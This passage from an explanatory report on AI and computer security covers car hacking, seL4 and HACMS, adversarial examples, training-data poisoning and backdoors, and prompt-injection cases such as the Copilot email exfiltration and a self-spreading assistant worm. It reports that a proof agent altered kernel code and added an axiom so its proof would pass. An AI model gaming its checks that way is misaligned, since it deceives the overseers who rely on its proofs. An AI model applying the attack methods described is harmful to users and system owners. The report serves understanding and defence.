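The Jeep could park itself and steer itself back into its lane, features that come closer to AI. Valasek and Miller exploited the computer-controlled steering that carmakers had added to make such features possible, and did not have to deceive the features themselves. The attack did not depend on how intelligent the parking system was. An intruder could get in through an ordinary open port, but automation increased the damage they could do once inside.

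These attacks give some support to the agenda's prediction that attacks would become more serious as AI systems took on critical roles. They give less support to the idea that AI systems needed their own kind of security, because closing unused ports, checking who sent a command and accepting only approved software were all established practice. Checkoway and colleagues said that none of their own recommendations was new.

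The sensor attacks are better evidence for a distinct problem. A driver who sees an empty road can ignore a false collision warning, but a fully automated car relies entirely on its sensors. Verified software, like the code that DARPA's HACMS programme put into a helicopter and a quadcopter, would not protect the car from these attacks if the proof assumed that the sensor readings were accurate.

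False lidar points may not be enough to mislead a vehicle, because other software, often a learned model, has to decide whether they are a car, a wall or nothing. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) described their work as the first security study of how automated vehicles perceive the world through lidar. It came four years after Petit and colleagues had produced false points. Altered road signs that fool a learned model are a different kind of attack, because the camera records the sign correctly and the model then misclassifies it.

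### Rules and attacks since then

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, which governments adopted in 2020. To get approval for a new type of vehicle, a manufacturer has to show that it manages cyber risks from the vehicle's development through its use on the road. It has to test its protections, watch for attacks and report on them. The European Union applied the rule to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024.

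The regulation also makes the manufacturer responsible for managing risks from suppliers. This addresses the weakness that Checkoway and colleagues found at the boundaries between components, but it does not by itself give carmakers the source code they lacked. The regulation's list of threats includes forged messages and false satellite signals. It leaves the choice of technical protections largely to the manufacturer, so an approved car may still have unsigned messages on its internal network. The United States is not bound by the regulation and has relied mostly on voluntary guidance and recalls.

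Researchers have continued to find similar flaws. In April 2025 the security company PCAutomotive showed that it could hack into a 2020 Nissan Leaf through Bluetooth, stay connected over the mobile network and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. As with the Jeep, the attack reached the controls through the entertainment system. The Leaf was built before the UN rule applied.

In January 2025, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a website for Subaru employees that had let them unlock and start customers' cars and see a year of the cars' location history. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report. No improvement to the cars' own software would have prevented the attack, because the commands came from Subaru's real servers. The UN regulation lists such servers among the threats, but the accounts at risk were mainly in the United States, Canada and Japan, and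 of these countries, only Japan applies the regulation.

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several commercial walking robots, including humanoid ones, from the Chinese company Unitree. The robots received their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, and they all used the same built-in encryption key. Anyone nearby who knew the key could take over a robot, which could then infect others within range on its own. Unlike the Raven, which accepted commands from anyone on its network, the Unitree robots required a key, but extracting it from one robot was enough to attack the rest.

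## Can mathematically verified software keep attackers out?

Valasek and Miller reached the Jeep's brakes through its radio. Mathematically verified software can block routes like that, because engineers can prove that a program in one part of a computer cannot alter another part. It gives less protection against attackers who use a route the designers left open on purpose, for example by sending false data through a sensor or a command with a stolen password. Until 2026, verification was also so expensive that engineers mostly reserved it for small programs.

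### The seL4 microkernel

The *kernel* of an operating system controls the computer's memory and processor, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can often take over the rest of the system. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, including device drivers and file systems. With a *microkernel*, these run as ordinary programs, and the kernel only keeps programs separate, divides processor time among them and passes messages between them.

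The best-known verified microkernel is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Heiser, one of its developers, writes in *seL4* (2026) that it was the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct, and calls it "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)".

Programs on seL4 can use a part of the system only if they hold a *capability* for it, which combines a reference to that part with a set of rights. For example, a program cannot start or stop another thread, or running task, unless it has a capability for that thread, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. If the Jeep's radio had run on seL4, its designers could have kept the component that listened to the mobile network from changing the software on the neighbouring chip. Valasek and Miller might still have taken over that component,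 but they would have had no way to reach the brakes from it.

### From the specification to the machine code

The proof starts from an abstract specification, which describes what the kernel should do but not how. For example, it might require the kernel to choose a waiting thread to run next, and leave the method of choosing to the C code. Klein's team then proved that the specification allows everything the C code can do. Logicians call this *refinement*.

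The argument goes one step at a time. Let R(a, c) mean that a state a of the specification and a state c of the C program describe the same situation, with the same programs holding the same capabilities. The team had to prove, for every possible step, that:

if R(a, c) holds and the C program can move from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

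So if the two start in matching states, they stay matched however long the kernel runs. If the kernel contained a stray read like Heartbleed's, that read would have no counterpart in the specification, and the proof would fail at that point. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked the whole proof.

A compiler still has to translate the C code into machine code, and a faulty compiler could introduce a bug. For one family of 32-bit Arm processors, the team also proved that the compiled binary matches the C code, so users of that version do not have to trust the compiler.

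None of this would make seL4 secure if its specification let every program write anywhere. The team therefore proved further theorems about the specification, which also hold for the code because the code refines the specification. *Integrity* means that a program can change only what the access policy permits. If program A has only the right to send messages to program B, the only things it can change outside itself are B's message buffer and the record that B was waiting for a message. Another theorem shows that A can never acquire more rights than the policy gives it.

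*Confidentiality* means that a program cannot learn about another program's data or activity without permission. It is a more flexible form of the non-interference test that Morrisett described for SAFE, because the policy can allow information to flow along a named route. For example, a camera program might be able to send pictures to an encryption program, which can then send them to a radio, while the camera program has no direct access to the radio.

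Confidentiality is harder to achieve in practice than integrity. Proofcraft (2026), the company where Klein is chief scientist, reported that the confidentiality proof used to require a timetable for processor time that stayed fixed while the system ran. In June 2026 the company delivered a verified way to switch between timetables, for example after start-up. Two months later it finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. Researchers had first proved confidentiality for seL4 in 2013, so moving a proof to new hardware can be slow even when the main ideas exist.

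### Cost and assumptions

According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the original verification of the seL4 kernel took about 22 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of C. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the proofs ran to about 200,000 lines, and that re-verifying the kernel after the team added one feature took about another person-year. The same paper cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so doubling the statement would make the proof about four times as long.

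The proof depends on the hardware working as its makers describe. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report on a project that used seL4, excludes Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. It also excludes attacks in which an attacker chills the memory chips and reads their contents after the power goes off. In both cases the attacker breaks an assumption of the proof, as Morrisett predicted.

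Start-up was another gap. The original proof assumed that the kernel's start-up code was correct. Another program then creates the partitions and hands out the capabilities, and a mistake in that program could give the camera software access to the flight controls before the kernel had anything to enforce. The team proved a precise model of this program correct, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the proof did not yet cover its actual code.

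The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing. Two programs on one processor may share a cache, a small store of recently used data. A spy program can fill the cache, wait, and time how long it takes to read its data back. Slow reads mean the other program has pushed some of the spy's data out, and the pattern can reveal what the other program was doing. The kernel's specification does not include the cache. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes efforts to prove that seL4 prevents such leaks, but these efforts rely entirely on a new "contract" about how the hardware behaves, which processor makers would have to honour.

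### Tags on every piece of data

A kernel separates programs from one another but does not protect a program from its own bugs. In the Heartbleed attack, the message and the passwords were both in the web server's own memory, so seL4 would have allowed the server to read them.

DARPA's SAFE design dealt with errors inside a program. Its processor checked the labels, or tags, on everything an instruction used before letting the instruction finish. To save time, it kept a table of recent decisions. When a combination of tags wasn't in the table, trusted software made the decision and added it.

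Suppose a server stores a four-character message in memory cells 100 to 103, and a password in cells 104 to 111. The software that hands out memory tags the message cells blue and the password cells red. It also gives the server a blue-tagged pointer to the message, which is a value that holds the message's address. A program may read a cell only through a pointer of the same colour.

An attacker now asks for the message back and claims that it is 12 characters long. The server reads cells 100 to 103. At cell 104, the pointer is blue and the cell is red, so the processor stops the server before it copies the first character of the password. The programmer's mistake is still there, and the attacker may be able to crash the server with it, but the attacker gets no data.

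This is a simplified version. SAFE's designers also planned pointers that carried the limits of their own block of memory, which would catch the same mistake.

Tags can also keep secrets from leaving the machine, as with the hospital's patient records. The hardware must also put the "secret" tag on anything the server calculates from a secret. An encrypted reply is calculated using a secret key, so this rule would block all such replies unless someone made an exception. The code that removes the "secret" tag after encryption needs careful checking, because a flaw there could let secrets out.

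SAFE did not become an ordinary commercial computer, but phone makers have adopted a simpler form of tagging. Arm's version gives each 16-byte chunk of memory one of 16 tags. Google made it available on the Pixel 8 in 2023, and Apple built a version into the iPhone 17 in 2025. With so few tags, two unrelated chunks may share a tag by chance, so Arm's version is less reliable protection than SAFE's design would have been.

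### The agenda's two bugs

Heartbleed, one of the agenda's two examples, closely resembles the case of the red and blue cells, except that OpenSSL put incoming messages into a reusable buffer that was larger than most of them. If the hardware had only blocked reads past the end of the buffer, an attacker could still have read remnants of earlier messages inside it. OpenSSL would have had to tag each message separately for the hardware to stop the read at the end of the current one.

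The Bash bug let attackers run commands without any stray read. Some web servers passed details from a visitor's request, such as the name of the browser, to the command program Bash in named variables. Such a variable could hold the definition of a small program, and when Bash loaded the definition, it also ran any commands that came after it. An attacker could therefore send a definition followed by a command as the browser's name, and Bash would run the command.

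SAFE's hardware could have tagged everything from the network as untrusted, and Bash could have refused to run untrusted text. But somebody would have had to think of that rule, and the designers of Bash had not expected variables to come from strangers. Likewise, a proof of Bash's correctness would have exposed the bug only if the specification said that loading a variable must never run a command.

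seL4 would not have stopped the command either, though it could have limited the damage. The attacker would have had the web server's capabilities and no others. That might protect the payroll system on the same machine, but it would not protect a customer database that the web server needed for its work.

### The HACMS experiment

DARPA's HACMS programme tested verified software against professional attackers from 2012 to 2017. Researchers developed their tools on a hobby quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that a red team attacked both aircraft at the start and again after each of the three 18-month phases.

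The original aircraft were easy to attack. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the red team could take over the quadcopter's unencrypted radio link or flood it with messages. The team compromised the helicopter in less than an hour through memory and configuration errors in components from other suppliers, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose.

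Each aircraft had a flight computer, which controlled the motors or rotors, and a mission computer, which handled the radio and the camera. The researchers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into partitions. They rewrote the code for communicating with the ground and the flight computer, and put it in one partition. They left the camera software in another, on an ordinary copy of Linux that they expected to have flaws. They also added a check that commands came from an authorized ground station.

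The red team had the source code and design documents, and had attended design meetings. DARPA's *HACMS* page says they then had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA next gave them full administrator's rights in the camera partition, as if they had already hacked it, but they could not get out of it. In a similar test on the quadcopter, an attacker started a program that keeps copying itself until it uses up the computer's capacity. This disrupted the camera's partition, but the aircraft kept flying.

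The final flight took place in Arizona on 9 February 2017. DARPA describes it as an attempt to hack the helicopter with two test pilots' lives at risk, while Rockwell Collins gives a calmer account of two prepared attacks with a safety pilot on board. In the first attack, a small device plugged into a USB socket imitated a keyboard and repeatedly commanded the camera to fold away. This worked on the original software, but on the new version seL4 confined the virus to the partition that recorded flight data.

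In the other attack, Boeing altered the camera software to give false coordinates outside the helicopter's permitted area. The helicopter was in a mode that made it circle whatever the camera was pointed at. Isolation could not stop this attack, because the camera had permission to send coordinates. Instead, a separate program kept comparing the helicopter's position and speed with the boundary, and made it circle inside the boundary if it was about to cross.

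The six weeks of attacks are better evidence than the flight, because the red team could try whatever it wanted. It found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since, including at a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. That is weaker evidence, because it is unclear how hard people tried.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from proof, because the researchers also added authentication, moved to a safer programming language, divided up the software and gave the helicopter's mission computer a newer processor, and there was no comparison aircraft with the same design and an unverified kernel. Encrypting the quadcopter's radio link alone would have stopped some of the original attacks. Still, the camera test depended directly on isolation, and it is hard to think of a more demanding test of isolation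 than giving experts the source code and their own partition.

### How much of the aircraft was verified?

DARPA says the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods". That phrase covers much weaker guarantees than seL4's. Ivory, the language they used for the flight controls, prevents most memory errors but does not check that a control algorithm is correct. According to Rockwell Collins, a proof that Ivory always produces memory-safe code was still in progress. The quadcopter's software also had about 2,500 automatic checks for errors such as division by zero, and nobody had proved that the checks would never fail.

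The helicopter had more unverified code. Its flight computer ran a commercial operating system with no comparable proof, and its innermost control loop was still the old C code. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer had no direct contact with the outside world. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that they had reached a high level of robustness "without formal proof of its overall security".

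Device drivers caused the most trouble. To prove a driver correct, engineers need an accurate description of the device, and for the hobbyist chips even the data sheets often contained mistakes. One communication driver failed to clear a signal from its device, so the signal kept interrupting other work until the quadcopter failed. The failure occurred only under heavy load, and the team fixed it two weeks before a demonstration. Another driver's clock ran a third too slow. These were accidents, but an attacker who could trigger such a failure would not need to defeat seL4.

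The requirements also left out some attacks. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized user may give any command, "including commands that would crash or otherwise destroy" the aircraft, because a military operator might have a reason to do so. They saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who took over that user's identity. The flaw in Subaru's website had the same effect, since the cars received properly formed commands from Subaru's own servers. Designers can forbid some harmful commands in advance, as the boundary check does, but the helicopter's version handled only a simple rectangle. The researchers also could not prevent radio jamming, and required only that the aircraft respond sensibly if it lost contact.

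### Proofs written by AI

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a checker can reject their mistakes. Thousands of bad attempts do no harm as long as the checker is sound and a person has chosen the right theorem.

Early work in 2026 tested whether models could re-prove theorems from the seL4 project. The system in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%). *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6%, but on a different set of seL4 theorems, so the two percentages are not comparable. Its system used a specially trained model to generate one proof step at a time, repaired faulty steps automatically, ran the steps in Isabelle and discarded dead ends. In both cases, people had already done the hard work of dividing the kernel's correctness into statements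 of manageable size.

General-purpose models looked less promising in that research. Two of them recognised that a sample theorem came from seL4 but could not correctly use one of the project's standard proof commands. By the autumn, general-purpose models were producing complete proofs of real software.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Anthropic's Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system. Many copies of the agent worked in parallel while the two researchers planned the proof and designed its main concepts. The work turned up 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. The theorem is about the actual bytes that the processor runs and covers the start-up code, sudden power cuts and several processor cores working at once. This closes some of the gaps in seL4's original proof. Unlike seL4's confidentiality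 theorem, however, it does not show that one program cannot leak data to another.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz service already tested these libraries by running them on many varied inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into theorems about every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026) and total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

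| | seL4 | xv6 | Open-source libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | About 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 239 entry points in 123 libraries |
| Lines of proof | About 200,000 | About 1.6 million | About 180 million |
| Effort | About 22 person-years | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents | A few weeks |
| What the proof guarantees | The kernel follows its specification and keeps programs apart | The kernel never corrupts itself, and certain commands print the right output | The program exits normally, with no crash or memory error |
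| Main gaps | Timing leaks, original start-up code | Leaks between programs, any promise that the system keeps responding | Every other kind of bug |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent at most about one person-year on xv6, assuming both worked on it every day, compared with 22 for seL4. The comparison is rough because they had much better tools and could build on earlier research, including seL4. Their proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, roughly ten times as many as seL4's, partly because it covers hardware details. A program called Rocq checks the proof, so people don't have to read most of those lines.

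The proofs for the libraries address bugs like Heartbleed much better than bugs like the one in Bash. The theorem rules out a library reading past the end of its memory on any permitted input, but a program that ran an attacker's hidden command and then exited normally would still satisfy it.

Other developers have reached similar scales. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal, down to machine instructions.

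Keeping proofs up to date may become easier too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their whole proof to a different checker, Lean. But several times, when they asked an agent for a major change, it produced more and more lemmas without getting closer to finishing. The agents filled in details well but were poor at inventing the concepts that kept a proof manageable. For example, the researchers had to make them reason about the file system using ideas such as files and directories instead of raw disk blocks.

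### Proving the wrong thing

As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification becomes more important. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of programming problems with formal specifications. They judged 80 of its 161 specifications arguably wrong, although CLEVER's creators had accepted every one. A model could prove that its program meets one of these specifications even if the program doesn't do what people wanted.

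Security software has the same problem. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Tobias Philipp reported on a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including cryptography and the protocol that protects web traffic. An automatic prover proved 49,280 conditions about the code, and supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying the code by hand. Several critical defects still got through, because meeting the prover's conditions did not guarantee that the software was secure. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company that has an interest in this claim, but the results from CLEVER and Philipp both support it.

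An AI agent may also change what it has to prove. While verifying a buggy function in the xv6 kernel, an agent altered the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. It had not noticed the bug and made these changes to get the proof to pass. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a system that automatically listed every axiom behind the main theorem. Anyone who relies on a proof by AI needs a similar list and a main theorem short enough for people to read and understand.

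### Systems that contain a neural network

A neural network could run in a partition like the one for the helicopter's camera. seL4 could then ensure that the network sent its results only to the components its designers had chosen. It could also stop other programs from reading or changing the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a car, an intruder who took over the entertainment system could not tamper with the network that reads road signs. The proof makes no assumptions about what a partitioned program does, so these guarantees hold however the network behaves. This also makes verified kernels candidates for containing AI.

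Large neural networks are harder to isolate because they usually run on graphics processors, which can read and write the main memory directly. A hardware unit can restrict which memory these processors reach, but designers then have to trust that unit and set it up correctly. Large systems also use many processor cores. In April 2026, Klein reported on continuing work to extend the seL4 proofs to several cores, with a separate copy of the kernel on each.

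A verified kernel does not make the network's outputs correct. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, seL4 will pass the error to the driving software unchanged, and an attacker can sometimes cause such an error by altering the sign. Engineers could try to verify the network as well, but they would need a specification of what a stop sign looks like in every possible image, and nobody knows how to write one. They can instead check some of the network's outputs with a simpler program, as the helicopter's designers did with the false coordinates. That worked because they could define the permitted area exactly. A car could similarly check a speed limit against a map, but it couldn't check for pedestrians this way because no map shows where they will be.

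## How can a learned model be manipulated when its code is correct?

An attacker can make a neural network give a wrong answer even if its code works as intended. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, published in December 2013, about a year before the 2015 agenda. They altered photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference, and an image classifier then labelled a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers call an input like this an *adversarial example*.

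Neither security passage in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* mentions adversarial examples. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* cites Szegedy and colleagues once, under the heading of control rather than security. It asks how the "discontinuity/instability" of deep learning might affect agents that learn by trial and error, and what new risks could result. There, the survey treats the instability as a possible cause of erratic behaviour, not as something an attacker could exploit.

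Security researchers were already studying deliberate attacks of this kind. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled a contest between a learned spam filter and spammers who reword their messages to get past it. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded a learned detector of malicious PDF files.

As a safeguard, the survey suggested that an agent should need "at least two distinct perspectives" on a situation before deciding what it is. This would work best if the perspectives were very different, like a camera and a map, because a second neural network may repeat the first one's mistake. Szegedy and colleagues found that many images made to fool one network also fooled another trained on different examples.

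### How small changes add up

In December 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier decides whether a picture shows a speed limit sign by multiplying each input x by a weight w and adding up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The higher the score s, the more likely the classifier is to answer "speed limit". An attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε. To raise the score as much as possible, they add ε to every input with a positive weight and subtract ε from every input with a negative one. The score then rises by

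ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εnm,

where m is the average size of the weights. The change to each input stays tiny, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If these values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255. With an average weight of only 0.01, changing every input by one step can raise the score by

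150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Suppose the picture shows a stop sign and the picture's original score is −3. A standard formula for turning a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), gives a 5% chance that the sign is a speed limit sign. After the attack, the score is 2.9 and the probability is 95%.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because about half of the changes would raise it and half would lower it, so they would nearly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.01, noise would typically shift the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the attacker's changes would. A classifier can therefore pass tests with noisy pictures and still be easy to attack.

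Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many neural networks respond to small changes in their input almost as a weighted sum would, because designers choose components that are easy to train. Their attack calculates whether raising each pixel value would increase or reduce the network's error, then moves every value one small step in the direction that increases it. In one example, a network identified an image of a panda with 57.7% confidence, but after the attack it labelled the image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The calculation requires the network's weights, but an attacker without them can calculate the changes using a similar network, and the altered image may also fool the target.

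This explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, but not why networks rely on patterns that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested one possible reason, which is that these patterns help to identify what ordinary photographs show. They altered small photographs so that a network mistook a dog for a cat, for example, and then labelled the dog "cat". Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network that learned only from these photographs and labels still classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, when guessing would have scored 10%, so the invisible patterns must have been useful clues.

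This looks like a validity problem under the agenda's definitions. The training process rewarded correct answers on ordinary photographs, and the network learned to give them in a way its designers did not want. It becomes a security problem when somebody uses the same patterns to control the network's answer.

### Stickers on road signs

Changing individual pixels requires access to the image after the camera has taken it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues instead put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, in positions computed to fool their classifier from many distances and angles. The classifier classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph in the stationary test and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

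The classifier's task was easier than that of a car's software, because the researchers gave it pictures already cropped to the sign. Jiajun Lu and colleagues reported in 2017 that stop signs from an earlier version of this work did not fool standard detectors, which first have to find the sign in a whole scene. Eykholt's group then designed new posters and stickers to fool one such detector. The posters made it miss the stop sign in more than 85% of frames indoors and in 72.5% outdoors.

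Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular car, but most did much worse than the original papers suggested, probably in part because many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to fool the system almost all the way to the junction, since a single correct reading may be enough to defeat the attack. The same memory could help an attacker make the car detect a sign that isn't there.

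### Defending image classifiers

The most successful defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the network the right answers to them. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a classifier of handwritten digits and reduced its error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But their attack altered each image in a single step, and attackers can take many smaller steps and adjust the direction after each one.

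In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network to resist such attacks, using small photographs in ten categories. It classified about 46% of attacked photographs correctly, and its accuracy on untouched photographs fell from about 95% to 87%. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had raised accuracy to about 74% on attacked photographs and 94% on untouched ones, using far more computing power. The attacker in these tests could change each colour value by only about 3% of its range, so even the 2024 network misclassified about a quarter of the photographs after barely visible changes.

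Many other defences have seemed stronger than they were because their designers tested them only against existing attacks. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked mainly by making it hard to calculate how to change an image's pixels to fool the model. The researchers got around this, breaking six of the seven completely and the other partly.

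Mathematical proof can help a little, because engineers can at least specify that a slight change to the picture must not change the answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) obtained guarantees of this kind by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking the network's most common answer. For 49% of the photographs in a standard large test, they could guarantee a correct answer, with very high statistical confidence, against any change of total size up to 0.5. Total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 150,528 inputs in the earlier example by one step gives a total of about 1.5, so the guarantee would not cover even that invisible change. Certifying one picture took about 100,000 runs of the network.

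### Poisoned training data

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In this taxonomy, attacks like the altered stop sign are *evasion*, because they change the input to a finished model. In *poisoning*, the attacker interferes earlier, for instance by adding harmful examples to the training data. *Privacy* attacks extract information about the model or its data. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy also includes attacks through the supply chain and prompts.

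Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg added pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note to a training set and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network recognised ordinary stop signs but misread more than 90% of those with a note. Its owner could test it on thousands of ordinary signs without noticing a problem, and checking the code line by line would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the learned weights.

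In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. They tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the largest learned from more than 40 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large language models harder to poison because they learn from so much text.

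About 250 documents planted in the training text were enough to make the trained models produce gibberish whenever they were given a short trigger phrase. Each document contained the phrase followed by gibberish. For the largest model, these documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have needed to plant about 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of about 420,000.

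A backdoor that produces gibberish is fairly harmless, and it is less certain that the same number of poisoned documents would work for complicated behaviour or much larger models. Souly and colleagues did find the same pattern when they poisoned *fine-tuning*, the later, smaller stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that this could be cheap for images. Some large collections are only lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses belong to domains whose owners have let them expire. For $60, the researchers could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in a collection of 400 million, or about 40,000 pictures. The publisher of a collection can defend against this by including a digital fingerprint of each image, so that users can reject any file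 that has changed. However, users who do this also lose images that a website has merely resized.

### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker may not need any mathematics to manipulate a language model. In *prompt injection*, the attacker puts text into material that the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. In the most serious cases, the user is a victim and the instruction comes from somebody else's web page or email. Trying to persuade a chatbot to break its own rules is a different technique, usually called jailbreaking.

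The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with *SQL injection*, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written website might paste whatever a visitor types as a surname into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead can then make the database delete or reveal its records. The Bash bug was similar, since a program ran commands in text that it should have stored.

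Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input, such as a surname, to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as part of the command. Language models have no such separation, because the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page the model reads all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritise their rules, but training produces only a tendency to follow these distinctions, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

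A strict separation would also make models less useful, because a user may want an agent to follow instructions it reads, such as the installation guide on a software maker's website. The agent has to work out whose instructions to follow and for what purpose.

In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's email and files. An attacker only had to send the worker an email containing instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot about a related subject, it would find the email and follow the instructions, which were to put confidential information into the web address of an image. The worker's browser would then request that address from the attacker's server, giving the attacker the information without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had not affected any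 customers.

Written words can also mislead models that interpret images. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a model trained on captioned pictures identified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. *CHAI*, a 2025 paper by Luis Burbano and colleagues, applied the idea to cars and drones. They used a computer to choose the words, colours and position of signs that would give orders to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. The signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of trials against a system that tracks objects from a drone, 81.8% against a driving system and 68.1% against a drone looking for a safe place to land.

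A person can easily read these signs, unlike the pixel changes in an adversarial example. A driver would probably ignore a home-made "turn left" sign beside a crossing full of pedestrians. The researchers fooled a small robotic car in a real building, but most of their tests used simulations or recorded images, so the percentages are weak evidence about cars on public roads.

### Trust between systems

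*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* came closest to this problem when it predicted that networked AI systems would "have to intelligently manage their trust". The reputation models it suggested help against dishonest participants, but they work less well against prompt injection, because an honest participant can pass on an attacker's text.

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote a message that made an email assistant carry out a harmful task and copy the message into its replies, which spread it to other people's assistants. Each new victim received it from a real contact with a good record.

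AI agents may also trust one another too readily. In July 2025 Matteo Lupinacci and colleagues reported trying to get 17 language models to install malicious software. Seven did so when the instruction was in the user's prompt, but 14 did when it came from another agent. Developers had presumably put more effort into training these models to resist dangerous requests from people than from other agents.

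An agent needs to know where text originally came from, as well as who delivered it. Suppose the hospital's maintenance agent receives a summary of suppliers' notices from a second agent that has never made a mistake. If one of the notices is fake, the summary may contain the attacker's instruction. A reputation model would score the summary highly, but a label like those in DARPA's SAFE design could record that part of it came from an unknown sender.

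### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, aided in part by the exchange's own AI. According to the company's account, described in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool in June that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.

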